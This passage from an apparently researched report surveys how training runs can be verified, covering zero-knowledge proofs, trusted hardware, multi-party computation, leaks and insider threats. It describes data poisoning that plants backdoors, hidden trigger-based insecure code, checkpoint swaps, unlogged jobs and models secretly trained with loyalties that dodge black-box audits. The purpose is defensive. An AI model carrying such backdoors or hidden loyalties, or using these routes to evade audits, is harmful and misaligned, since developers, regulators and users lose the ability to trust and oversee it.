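Finally, whoever checks the proof has to trust their own computer, since malware could turn a rejection into an acceptance. This is much easier to guard against than tampering in someone else's data centre. The verifier in zkLLMPoT is a separate program that needs no GPU and finishes in under half a second, so a regulator can run it on several computers from different manufacturers. The regulator can also pay for a second, independently written program and compare the results.

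### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a perfect proof does not show where the committed data came from. Akgül and colleagues include the source and licence of each example in the Merkle tree, but the developer fills in these labels. A developer can mark a pirated book as licensed and still produce a valid proof.

The commitment does make it possible to examine the data later. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes *ZkAudit*, in which the developer first proves that its committed weights came from its committed dataset, and auditors can then ask for the result of a function of their choice. A rights holder could ask how many entries contain a certain passage from one of its books. A false label would not help the developer there, although a simple search might miss a paraphrase of the passage.

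A proof does not show that the training procedure is harmless either. A thousand examples could teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and training on them would still follow the update rule. A zero-knowledge proof makes the problem harder to spot, because the verifier never sees the examples.

The version of training that the developer proves differs from the real training because the two represent numbers differently. Developers train with floating-point numbers, which can represent very small and very large values. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so they multiply each value by a fixed scale and round it. With a scale of 2^16, the smallest possible change is 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. If a training step should change a weight by 0.000001, the change rounds to zero. Akgül and colleagues recommend a scale between 2^12 and 2^16 and suggest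 that larger models may need 2^20.

The developer can train the model it releases in whole numbers, perhaps with some loss of speed or quality, so that customers get the exact weights the proof covers. Alternatively, it can train normally and prove a parallel run in whole numbers. The two runs then gradually diverge, so the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers use.

A third option is to accept small differences. Akgül and colleagues let each updated weight differ from the exact result by up to a set tolerance, to allow for an honest trainer's rounding errors. A dishonest trainer could shift a weight by the full tolerance in the same direction at every step. With a tolerance of 0.000015, the shift would reach 0.15 over 10,000 steps, which is more than the typical size of a weight in a large language model. Approximate replay has the same weakness.

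Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* that existing systems verify a rounded calculation and give no direct guarantee about the exact result. They designed what they believe is the first efficient proof system in which both the prover and the verifier calculate approximately. An honest prover always passes if its answer is within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact one, and any prover whose answer is off by more than a larger distance Δ fails with high probability.

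A cheating prover can shrink its error a little in each round until it falls within the tolerance. Das and colleagues prevent this by setting the tolerances backwards from the last check, so that a large error at the start almost certainly remains too large at every later check. The precision this requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations that must run in sequence. Each training step depends on the one before, so a long run would need very high precision if the prover treated it as one calculation. An honest floating-point run might also drift so far from the exact result that it fails the checks. The work is theoretical so far and covers only circuits made of additions and multiplications.

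A proof also leaves open whether the developer carried out other runs.

### Which training runs are within reach

Proving a training step takes far longer than carrying it out, which limits the claims a developer can prove. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) started with logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The same year, zkDL covered training a neural network with eight layers and 10 million weights.

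Sun and colleagues designed zkDL for a company that must prove to a government agency that it used the network and training procedure they had agreed on beforehand. They assume the agency checks the proof honestly but would like to learn the company's secrets. zkDL takes less than a second to prove each update with batches of 64 images, partly because it groups similar operations from many layers and steps and proves them together, without having to follow the order of training.

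*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which proves that committed weights came from training on a committed dataset and hides both from the verifier. After every iteration, the prover issues a commitment to the current weights and a proof that covers all the training so far. The developer doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop, and the verifier needs about a tenth of a second to check the proof, however long training lasts.

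The prover needs a good deal longer. The preprint gave 22 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, on batches of 16. Liang and colleagues give about 15 minutes for the published version. For 10,000 iterations, this comes to

10,000 × 15 minutes = 150,000 minutes ≈ 104 days.

That is a fairly short training run. With batches of 16, the network would see 160,000 images, which is just over three passes through a collection of 50,000.

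Newer systems are faster or handle larger models. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves complete training steps for a recurrent network (an older type of text model) with 12 million weights, taking 70 seconds per iteration.

zkLoRA reaches billions of weights because it uses LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains only small matrices added to it. The prover still has to account for calculations through the whole model, but it has far fewer updates to prove. Liao and colleagues tested models with 3 to 13 billion weights on one A100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. A step with a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds to prove, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. The verifier needed less than four seconds.

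Akgül and colleagues report 17 to 31 seconds per step for the same kind of fine-tuning. They do not give the model's size, so their result is hard to compare with the others.

| System | What it trains | Time per step | Time for 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL (2023) | All 10 million weights | Under 1 second | Under 3 hours |
| Kaizen (2024) | All 10 million weights | About 15 minutes | About 104 days |
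| SUMMER (2025) | All 12 million weights | 70 seconds | About 8 days |
| zkLoRA (2025) | Small additions to a model with 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes, including commitments | About 93 days |

The systems ran on different hardware with different batch sizes, so the table gives only a rough idea of their relative speed. A developer that has saved the intermediate weights can shorten the wait by using more machines to prove many steps at the same time, though the total work stays the same.

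Xia and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with zkLoRA, estimate that proving one zkLoRA step takes about a thousand times as long as running it. They attribute the gap partly to arithmetic, since AI chips are built for 8- or 16-bit numbers and many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, which takes far more memory than the model. In their own tests, proving a fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 13 billion weights required too much memory for a 40 GB GPU and took 327 seconds on an 80 GB one.

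The 6 × 10^24 operations in the running example would take a single H100 about 190 years. With a thousandfold overhead, proving them would take about 190,000 years of H100 time. This estimate is rough because the overhead comes from LoRA fine-tuning on a different chip, but it shows that proving the developer's whole run is far from practical. Proof is much more practical for a company that adapts an open model to its own documents. At zkLoRA's slowest speed, one GPU would take about three days to prove 300 steps with one example each.

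### Proving the loss instead of the training

zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, avoids most of this cost by leaving the training steps out of the relation. The prover only has to show what the finished model does with one set of texts:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, usually the loss, and a range of acceptable values. The trainer turns the model's architecture and the measure into a fixed set of equations.
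2. The trainer commits to the weights. This takes 138 to 206 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and the trainer can use the same commitment for later audits.
3. The auditor chooses the test text and sends it to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on the text. It then commits to the resulting loss and to the values that each layer of the model produced.
5. The trainer works backwards from the last layer. For each layer, it uses sumchecks and lookups to reduce a claim about the layer's output to one claim about its input and another about its weights.
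6. The auditor checks that the claim about each layer's input is exactly the claim that the layer below has to defend. This stops the trainer from combining pieces of different calculations.
7. The auditor checks the remaining claims about the test text directly. For claims about the weights and the layers' values, the trainer opens its commitments.
8. The auditor accepts if every check passes and the loss is within the range.

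In the threat model, the trainer can cheat in any way, for example by swapping in other weights, changing the architecture or reporting a false loss. The auditor follows the procedure but may try to work out the weights from what it receives.

Proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, using 512 tokens of text and one A100. Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions and added up the times, so a complete audit of a real model could take longer. The proof also uses a whole-number copy of the weights, which may behave slightly differently from the original. Proving time doesn't depend on the length of training, because the proof covers a single run of the finished model.

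The system is so much cheaper because it replaces a provenance claim with an outcome claim. Kaizen's relation contains the dataset, the update rule and every step between the first weights and the last. In zkLLMPoT, the relation is

v = L(W, S),

where v is the loss, L the measure, W the committed weights and S the auditor's text. The training data does not appear in it. A developer that had trained on pirated books would have to include them in its committed dataset to use Kaizen, and an auditor might later find them there. With zkLLMPoT, it need not commit to any dataset.

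An auditor can still choose texts that offer clues about the training data. In an earlier experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. A similar drop would support a developer's claim that it had specialised its model in medicine, but would not show which medical texts the developer used or whether it had a licence for them. If the auditor tests the model on a pirated book, an ordinary loss does not clear the developer, because a model can learn from a book without memorising it.

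The auditor cannot confirm the claim about computation from the loss either, since better data or a better training method can produce the same loss with fewer operations. The auditor also needs evidence that the committed weights belong to the model customers use, because the developer could commit to one model and serve another.

A hospital that wants to buy a model that predicts medical text well may need only an outcome claim. A regulator that asks whether the developer trained only on licensed data needs a provenance claim. For language models with billions of weights, step-by-step proofs can so far support a provenance claim only for short fine-tuning runs.

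## Keeping weights and data secret, and from whom

Suppose a hospital wants a language model that works well on its patient notes. A company has a suitable model but keeps the weights secret. Neither owns enough GPUs, so they rent a cluster from a cloud provider and fine-tune the model there. A health regulator wants evidence that they used only the notes of patients who had consented.

Everyone involved wants the run to be confidential, but that requirement is unclear until they name the party they want to keep out. The hospital wants to hide its notes from the cloud provider and perhaps from the company. The company wants to hide its weights from everyone, including the hospital. Neither wants to show the regulator more than it must, although the law may let the regulator demand the notes.

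### The verifier and the owner of the machine

A zero-knowledge proof hides the notes and the weights from the verifier. The regulator learns that the committed weights follow from the committed notes and can pass the proof on to anyone without revealing anything more.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness from the verifier, but normally not from whoever computes the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that the prover must hold the full witness in readable form, and in a proof of training the witness includes the notes, the weights and all the intermediate results. If the hospital and the company upload these to an ordinary rented server, its owner can copy them, and the proof will still be valid.

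Trusted hardware mainly protects against the machine's owner. According to Asad and Grunseid, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted session only after attestation passes. The regulator sees the attested hashes and whatever the program outputs. The company also cannot hide its training code, because the regulator or its laboratory has to review the program.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a design for renting GPUs from owners the customer doesn't trust. The customer still has to trust Intel, NVIDIA and the Intel service that checks attestations. The design also excludes leaks that the manufacturers' own threat models don't cover. Intel's model excludes physical attacks such as TEE.fail, so the design promises secrecy from the owner only if the owner doesn't physically attack the servers.

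### The manufacturer and a foreign state

Customers who rely on a GPU to keep weights secret have to trust its manufacturer. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as protected the whole time they are in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on weight theft, adds that this memory is not encrypted, because encryption would slow down every access too much. Instead, the GPU blocks unauthorised code from reading it. NVIDIA approves the firmware, so a dishonest NVIDIA could weaken the block and the chip would still pass inspection.

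A manufacturer could also work with a spy agency to issue valid attestations for a machine that protects nothing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that the design does not prevent this. They might not be able to read a run already under way on a genuine machine, but they could offer the hospital a fake machine for its next run. The hospital would check the attestation, find it valid and send its notes to the agency.

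A foreign state usually has to get at the weights or data through one of the other parties. It can order a cloud company on its territory to cooperate, pressure a chipmaker or break into the hospital's network. It can also store encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. If it only has a copy of a zero-knowledge proof, it is in the same position as any other verifier.

The table below also includes secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute on pieces of the data that are meaningless on their own.

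| Tool | Verifier | Owner of the machine | Chip manufacturer | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof computed on the prover's own machine | Learns only the statement | Is the prover | Learns nothing without a backdoor in the chip | Has to break into the prover's machine |
| Proof computed on an ordinary rented machine | Learns only the statement | Sees everything | Learns nothing without a backdoor in the chip | Can go through the owner |
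| Trusted hardware on a rented machine | Learns the attested hashes and the program's output | Sees only encrypted data, unless it breaks the hardware | Can vouch for a fake machine | Can go through the manufacturer, or through an owner who breaks the hardware |
| Secure multi-party computation | Gets no proof unless the parties add one | Sees only its own pieces, unless too many owners collude | Needs backdoors in several machines | Has to reach several owners |

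### The hospital's run

A zero-knowledge proof alone would not suit the hospital and the company. One of them would have to compute it, and would need the other's secret to do so. They could combine the proof with trusted hardware instead:

1. Both partners read the training program and calculate the hash they expect.
2. The cloud provider starts the program in a protected virtual machine. The program creates a fresh encryption key and includes the public half in its attestation.
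3. The hospital and the company each check the attestation, then encrypt the notes and the weights with that key.
4. The program checks the notes against the hospital's commitment, fine-tunes the model and computes a zero-knowledge proof of the run.
5. The regulator receives the commitments and the proof. An agreed recipient gets the finished weights in encrypted form.

The hardware now protects the secrets, and the proof supports the claim. If the cloud provider breaks the hardware, it can steal the notes and the weights, but it still can't produce a valid proof of a run that used other notes. This combination adds the long proving times of step-by-step proofs to the hardware's own slowdown. The proof also can't show that the patients consented, so the regulator has to compare the commitment with the hospital's consent records.

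The last step creates a problem that neither tool solves. Models can memorise parts of their training data, so if the company receives the finished weights, it may be able to extract patient notes. If the hospital receives them, it has the company's model. The partners could keep the finished model inside a protected machine and let the hospital send it questions, but anyone who can question the model can still try to extract the notes.

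### When secrecy and integrity fail together

The chip also stores the attestation key, so a flaw that exposes the chip's secrets can expose the key too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives the example of ÆPIC Leak, a bug that left old data in part of a processor's private register. An attacker could use it to read secrets from running programs and forge attestations without physical access to the machine. In the hospital's case, an attacker who exploited such a flaw could copy the notes and sign a false statement about which notes the program had used.

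Soundness doesn't depend on keeping the prover's secrets hidden. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proof system for the answers of commercial language models, assumes that the cheat is the provider and knows every secret, so a leak gives a cheat nothing new. *Prezta* (2026), which uses proofs to control access to computer systems, applies the same reasoning to a hired prover. A hacker who took over the server that computes the proofs would at worst get a log of attempted accesses, and could not let anyone in.

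Some proof systems do have one dangerous secret, which comes from a one-time setup. ZKAudit, the system that lets auditors ask questions about a committed dataset, can use such a setup. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) relies on a public setup with more than 75 participants, which is secure if at least one of them was honest. ZKAudit can also use a slightly different method that needs no such setup.

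A proof system can also lose its soundness while still keeping data secret. This has happened twice at Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. In March 2018 one of its cryptographers found that the setup procedure had produced extra numbers by mistake. Anyone who had them could turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another, and so counterfeit coins. Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019) reported that the flaw did not affect users' privacy.

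The more recent flaw was an equation missing from Orchard, a newer part of Zcash, from May 2022 until early June 2026. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found it with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and wrote a program that made unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. OSV's advisory, *Zebra* (2026), rates the damage to integrity as high and to confidentiality as none.

Because Orchard's payments stayed hidden, cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone used the flaw in those four years. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, think that unlikely, mainly because so few people could have found the flaw. They propose moving all the coins into a new pool and counting them as they leave the old one. A regulator that discovered a similar flaw in training proofs could not tell false proofs from true ones by inspecting them. It would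 have to ask each developer for a new proof against the same commitments, which works only if the developer has kept its data.

### What leaks when nothing breaks

A zero-knowledge proof hides the witness but reveals the statement being proved. ZKAudit keeps the weights secret but discloses the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers). The trainer also publishes one commitment per training example, so anyone can count the examples. In zkLLMPoT, the system for proving a model's loss, Liang and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows the architecture. A company that regards its architecture as a trade secret would have to use another system or disclose it. FlashProve-Next hides more of the architecture by giving every proof in a class the same size and number of checks, but the class still reveals the model's rough dimensions.

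The hospital has to be careful with hashes as well. Song warns that if the random number in a commitment leaks, an outsider can test guesses about the contents. This is a risk for short patient notes, which have few plausible contents. An attestation that lists a plain hash of each note, with no random number, has this weakness even without a leak.

Timing and data volume also reveal information. The cloud provider can see how long the run takes and how much encrypted data goes in and out, so it could estimate how many notes the hospital supplied. A verifier can learn something from how long a proof takes to arrive, so Song's design releases proofs at fixed deadlines, even if they are ready early.

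Repeated questions are harder to guard against, because each answer may be harmless on its own. Suppose the regulator uses ZKAudit to ask how many patients in the data have HIV, and the answer is 412. It then asks the same question but leaves out everyone born on 3 May 1961, and the answer is 411. If the regulator knows that only one of the patients was born that day, it now knows that this patient has HIV, even though both proofs were zero-knowledge.

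zkLLMPoT allows a similar attack through the loss. Liang and colleagues present the loss on a single text as a useful check for memorisation, but an auditor could also submit invented notes about many different people to find out whom the hospital had treated. The hospital can limit the number of questions and approve each one beforehand. It can also insist on a proof that the loss lies within an agreed range, without the exact figure.

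Designers of such systems usually state openly the limit of the secrecy they provide. *ZK-Value* (2026) is meant for cases such as hospitals selling patient data to a drug company and dividing the payment according to how useful each hospital's data was. Its stated guarantee is that outsiders learn nothing about the data beyond what the published scores reveal. The hospitals have to work out how much the scores themselves reveal before publishing them.

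### When an honest provider cannot produce a proof

In November 2026, Song described a leak caused by missing proofs. Many earlier systems produce proofs for a whole-number copy of the model, while the original answers customers. The two can give different answers on a long text or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. When this happens, an honest provider cannot prove its answer.

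Whether this happens depends on the activations, the intermediate values inside the model, which the proof should hide. A customer who gets an answer without a proof has therefore learned something about them. Suppose an attacker has two theories about a provider's hidden instructions to its model. Under one theory, a certain request fails once in 2^20 attempts, or about once in a million. Under the other, it never fails. If the first theory is true and the attacker sends the request 2^20 times, the chance of at least one failure is

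1 − (1 − 2^−20)^(2^20) ≈ 63%.

A single failure rules out the second theory. Strict zero knowledge therefore requires that honest providers never fail for numerical reasons, not even once in a million runs.

The provider might try to disguise a failed proof as a technical outage. Song shows that announcing an outage would also leak information, because the decision to announce it would depend on the same hidden values. An outage leaks nothing only if the provider bases that decision on public information, such as a bug it found in separate tests.

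FlashProve-Next instead proves the floating-point calculation itself and sets a rounding limit for each operation, wide enough for any honest result. In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 blocks of computation exceeded the limit. But the guarantee depends on the exact software. With a default setting in PyTorch, a common AI library, 2,268 of 3,024 rows in certain matrix multiplications exceeded the limit. A provider that overlooked this setting would fail to prove honest answers, and the leak would return.

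Song's argument concerns inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. Training gives an attacker far fewer chances, because the developer has one run to prove instead of millions of answers and can repair a failed proof in private before announcing anything. The danger is greater if the developer has promised a proof of every step by a fixed time and outsiders supply some of the data, because those outsiders could add unusual examples and watch for a delay.

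### Splitting the prover's role

With secure multi-party computation, the hospital and the company could train the model together without either seeing the other's secret, and without any single machine holding everything. They would split each number into random-looking shares. To split 140 between two machines, for example, the hospital picks a random number below 1,000, say 873, and sends it to one machine. It sends 267 to the other, because 873 + 267 = 1,140, and dropping the thousands leaves 140. Someone who sees only one share learns nothing about 140.

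The machines can add shared numbers without exchanging messages. If the company shares the number 25 as 610 and 415, the first machine adds 873 and 610 and drops the thousands to get 483, and the second adds 267 and 415 to get 682. Together these make 1,165, or 165 without the thousands, which is the sum of 140 and 25. To multiply shared numbers, the machines have to exchange messages, and training consists largely of multiplications. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an image network with only eight layers could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic and cost $450,000 in cloud fees, if the method has to withstand participants who cheat.

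Proofs for language models are slower still. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives about five minutes per token for running a finished model with 7 billion weights, so a 500-token summary would take about 42 hours. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites about 22 seconds for a newer system on a model of similar size. Fine-tuning needs more computation per token than running a finished model.

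Secrecy depends on the assumption that not too many of the parties collude. In *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024), up to t dishonest provers who pool their information learn nothing about the others' secrets except that the full witness is valid. If more than t collude, the guarantee no longer holds. The assumption is fairly safe for the hospital and the company, because they have good reason not to help each other cheat. But if both rent their machines from the same cloud provider, that provider holds all the shares and can combine them.

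In an ordinary multi-party computation, only the participants can tell that they followed the rules, so the regulator gets no proof. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) offers one remedy, in which each data holder commits to its dataset before training. The machines check the shares against these commitments, train the model together and then commit to the result, so an auditor can examine the result later.

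In *Experimenting with Collaborative zk-SNARKs* (2022), Ozdemir and Boneh had several parties produce a single zero-knowledge proof from a witness that none of them held in full. The verifier doesn't have to trust any of them. If they all collude, they can read the notes and the weights, but soundness still protects the verifier because together they are equivalent to one dishonest prover.

In early collaborative zkSNARKs, every server took at least as long as a single prover would have (Fang, Garg and colleagues, 2025, *Collaborative zkSNARKs with Sublinear Prover Time and Constant Proof Size*). More recent versions divide the work. In *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK and Its Application to Fully Distributed Proof Delegation*, 128 servers produced a proof more than 30 times as fast as one machine. That calculation had about two million (2^21) steps, whereas a model with 3 billion weights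 needs roughly 3 billion multiplications to process one token.

*Single-Server Private Outsourcing of zk-SNARKs* (Abbaszadeh, Hafezi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to outsource proving to a single server. It encrypts the most computationally intensive part of the work, so the server doesn't learn the witness, the statement or the proof. Outsourcing this way cuts the customer's own computation by up to 18 times and the waiting time by up to 8 times. Such methods are new, and *DFS* (Hu, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports a security flaw in an earlier private outsourcing scheme. Private outsourcing also covers only the proof, so the model must still be trained first on a machine that can read the training data and the weights.

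## A developer guarding its training runs against insiders

Administrators of the machines used for training can normally read the data and the weights, and often change them too, so a developer has reason to guard its runs against its own staff. The suspect is one employee, an administrator or a small group. The verifier is the company's security team, its internal auditors or its board, who want to know that the finished weights came from the approved data and code. They are allowed to look at everything and can rerun any part of the training.

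In October 2026, US federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). That case concerns company secrets, but *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) mentions a press report of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 report in which Anthropic acknowledged that it could not yet defend against sophisticated insiders.

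### What an insider could do

The most direct way for an insider to tamper with a training run is to add data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that outsiders can plant text on public websites but can't control whether it survives the developer's filters. An insider can read the filters and can also reach the private datasets for post-training, the later stages that shape how a model behaves. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At 1,150 tokens each, those documents would make up about three in every 100 million of the running example's 10 trillion tokens.

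An insider could also swap a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Crude changes, such as adding random noise, are easy to notice because they make the loss jump, but swapping in a poisoned model that the insider trained separately might not cause a jump.

Third, the insider might run an unlogged job to train the poisoned replacement or to build a model for somebody else. The record of the official run would not show this job, and ruling it out requires a completeness claim. The company can compare its job records with GPU usage, electricity consumption or cloud bills, which an outsider would struggle to obtain. But a job that uses eight GPUs for a day takes only 2.5% of that day's capacity on a cluster of 317, and could be mistaken for idle time or faults.

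### A provenance record for one run

Suppose the developer trains its model with 100 billion weights on those 10 trillion tokens. It could keep a record with ordinary software:

1. **Job request.** An engineer lists the code version, dataset, starting weights, settings and random seed, and signs the list with a personal key. A colleague reviews it and adds a second signature. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to GPUs, rejects requests that lack either one.
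2. **Code hash.** The scheduler packs the training program and its software libraries into one file and hashes it. The hash identifies the code, but nobody will have read all of it. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, examined 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to customer use. These projects depend on 11,508 packages and contain about 392 million lines of code.
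3. **Data hashes.** The record lists a hash of every data file, its source and the person who added it. Each filter or conversion gets an entry with the hashes before and after. For AI-generated text, the entry also names the model that wrote it.
4. **Checkpoint hashes.** At regular intervals the program saves the weights, the running averages that AdamW needs and its position in the data. It records a hash of all this together with the hash of the previous checkpoint.
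5. **Append-only log.** Every entry goes to a separate system with different administrators. Each entry contains a hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain. The auditors keep their own copy of the latest hash, which stops an administrator from quietly rebuilding the whole chain.
6. **Release.** Two people approve the final checkpoint. The machines that serve customers compare their weights with the approved hash at startup and regularly afterwards.

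A file added after approval changes the data hash, and a swapped checkpoint fails the comparison at release. These checks work only if the record links all the parts together. Xia and colleagues removed individual links from the records in *ReplayAudit*, their scheme for auditing fine-tuning. Without the link to the original model, a cheater could start from a different one. Without the link between batches and dataset, they could train on undeclared data, and without the checkpoint link they could forge the last checkpoint.

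Checkpoints take up a lot of space, unlike hashes. In the running example, the weights and AdamW's averages occupy about 1.2 terabytes at four bytes per number. With batches of 10 million tokens, the run has a million steps, so saving a checkpoint at every step would take 1.2 million terabytes. Saving one every thousand steps would take 1,200 terabytes, which a company that can pay for such a run can afford.

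*SciCheck* needs even less storage. The trainer publishes a single hash that covers all the checkpoints from one pass through the data, the verifier draws a few segments at random, and the trainer deletes the rest. This works well for a check soon after the run, but a security team that discovers a backdoor a year later may need the deleted checkpoints.

### AIBoMGen

In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built that produces a similar record automatically. They call the record an AI bill of materials, after the parts lists some software companies publish for their programs.

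An engineer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings through a restricted interface, and cannot log in to the training machine or run other code on it. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and compare the hashes with the files. The platform does not use trusted hardware, which Vandendriessche and colleagues consider expensive and restrictive, though they suggest adding it later.

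In tests on one computer with an RTX 3060, a consumer GPU, the platform took about 0.4 seconds to produce the record, however long training lasted. That added 3% to a 13-second job and 0.2% to a 231-second one. The platform also detected unauthorised changes to every type of file it had recorded. A frontier run would need more time for hashing, since 10 trillion tokens come to roughly 40 terabytes of text. At one gigabyte per second, a single machine would take 11 hours, but many machines can share the work.

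The restriction on code is a bigger obstacle. AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers) on tables and images, using Google's TensorFlow software. The platform's operators must vet anything else before an engineer can use it. Researchers at a frontier developer change their training code constantly and would find this hard to accept. A company could impose the rule more easily on the final runs before a release, when the code should be stable.

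The design also leaves its operators with a lot of power, because one key signs every record and whoever obtains it can sign false ones. An engineer could also get at the key through a model file, since some model files contain code that runs when the software loads them. AIBoMGen uses TensorFlow's safe loading mode and isolates each job, but an attacker who broke out of the isolation could falsify the record.

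### Matching hashes and rerunning steps

In April 2026, Cesarano and Monperrus argued that nobody can verify training by matching hashes. An independent party can rebuild ordinary software from its source code and get an identical file, so a different hash exposes tampering. Repeating a training run usually doesn't produce an identical file, because of the same rounding differences that complicate replay. A checkpoint's hash can show that the file hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not how it was made.

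Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The cluster signs the record as usual. If the company repeats the run on clean machines, the hash will differ, but it would also differ after an honest run. Signed records therefore only shift the company's trust from the file to whoever signs for it. They recommend matching hashes for repeatable steps, such as preparing data and converting file formats, and relying on attestation only for training.

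The argument holds for standard training software, but not for the repeatable kind that Donaghy and colleagues used for OPEN-1B. Xia and colleagues also reproduced, bit for bit, all 2,100 fine-tuning steps they evaluated on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Accuracy stayed within 0.011 percentage points of ordinary training. With such software, a rerun on clean machines would expose the attacker on the cluster, unless the backdoor came from the recorded data or code. Neither project trained a frontier-sized model. The company must also adopt the software before the run begins.

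### The administrator who controls the software

An administrator of the training machine can get a false record signed by changing the program after the scheduler has hashed it, or by sending false hashes for signature. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest keeping the signing key in a hardware security module, a separate device that never releases the key. This stops the administrator from copying the key, but the device will still sign a false record if the administrator's software submits one.

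Trusted hardware runs the training program, the hashing and the signing inside one protected environment. The administrator can stop the program but can't alter it unnoticed, unless the hardware or the program has a flaw. The program can also wait for confirmation from the separate log after each entry before continuing, so the administrator can't silently drop one.

| What the insider does | What the signed record shows | What trusted hardware adds |
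|---|---|---|
| Adds a file after approval | The data hash does not match | Little |
| Swaps the finished checkpoint | The hash at release does not match | Protects the comparison from an administrator of the serving machines |
| Changes the running program or signs false hashes | Nothing wrong | Prevents it, unless the insider finds a flaw or can open the machine |
| Runs an unlogged job | Nothing | Nothing, because the job can run outside the protected environment |
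| Gets a poisoned file approved | Nothing wrong | Nothing |

Physical attacks are less of a problem here than when a regulator suspects the whole company. TEE.fail requires both physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a company can give these to different people. If software administrators have no key to the server room and technicians have no passwords, an administrator would need a technician's help, and door records or seals on the server cases might expose them both.

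The company also has to keep the program hash that the verifier expects out of the administrator's control, since the administrator could otherwise approve an altered program. Flaws like ÆPIC Leak, which attackers can exploit without physical access, remain a danger. Because of the 10 to 13% slowdown, a company might begin with post-training. Those runs are usually much shorter, and Banerjee and Aarne think poisoning by insiders is more likely to succeed there.

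### Why a zero-knowledge proof adds little

The secrecy of a zero-knowledge proof is of little use when the company's auditors are allowed to see the data and weights. They can also use replay, which takes far less compute than a proof. In the running example, repeating 1,000 steps between two checkpoints would take the original 317 GPUs about five hours. Even rerunning all the training to check every batch would only double the compute, whereas a proof could multiply it by a thousand.

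A proof stays sound even if the suspect controls every machine the company owns, whereas replay needs at least a few machines that the suspect cannot access. But setting aside a small cluster with its own administrators meets that need and costs much less than proving the run.

Secrecy matters more if teams inside the company must keep data from one another. People quoted by AsiaOne say OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects. The amount of material may once have deterred spies, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. Banerjee and Aarne recommend similarly dividing the stages of data filtering among different teams, so that no single insider knows how to get past all of them.

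Suppose the training team needs to know that every document passed a filter, but must not learn how the filter works. The filter team could prove this in zero knowledge, but the teams' shared employer can instead appoint an auditor with access to both sides. The auditor reads the filter's code, reruns it on the original documents and signs the result. If even the auditor should not see the documents, the auditor can rerun the filter in a protected virtual machine that reveals only whether the hashes match.

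An auditor with access to every team's secrets is an attractive target for a spy or a rival. This risk is a good reason to use zero-knowledge proofs for small checks on data, such as showing that every document in one committed list also appears in another. It is a weak reason to prove the training run cryptographically, because the company can have someone rerun the training under restricted access.

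### A faithful record of poisoned data

If the approved dataset contains a poisoned file, every hash will still match and the attestation will be valid. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that AIBoMGen would not detect such a file, because it does not assess the data's quality or purpose. The company has to examine the dataset's contents separately.

The company can at least use the record to identify which contents to examine, and examining them may work better than testing the finished model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models of three sizes to secretly favour a particular person or group. Auditors who could only question the models detected few of these loyalties, even when they knew whom the model was meant to favour. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples.

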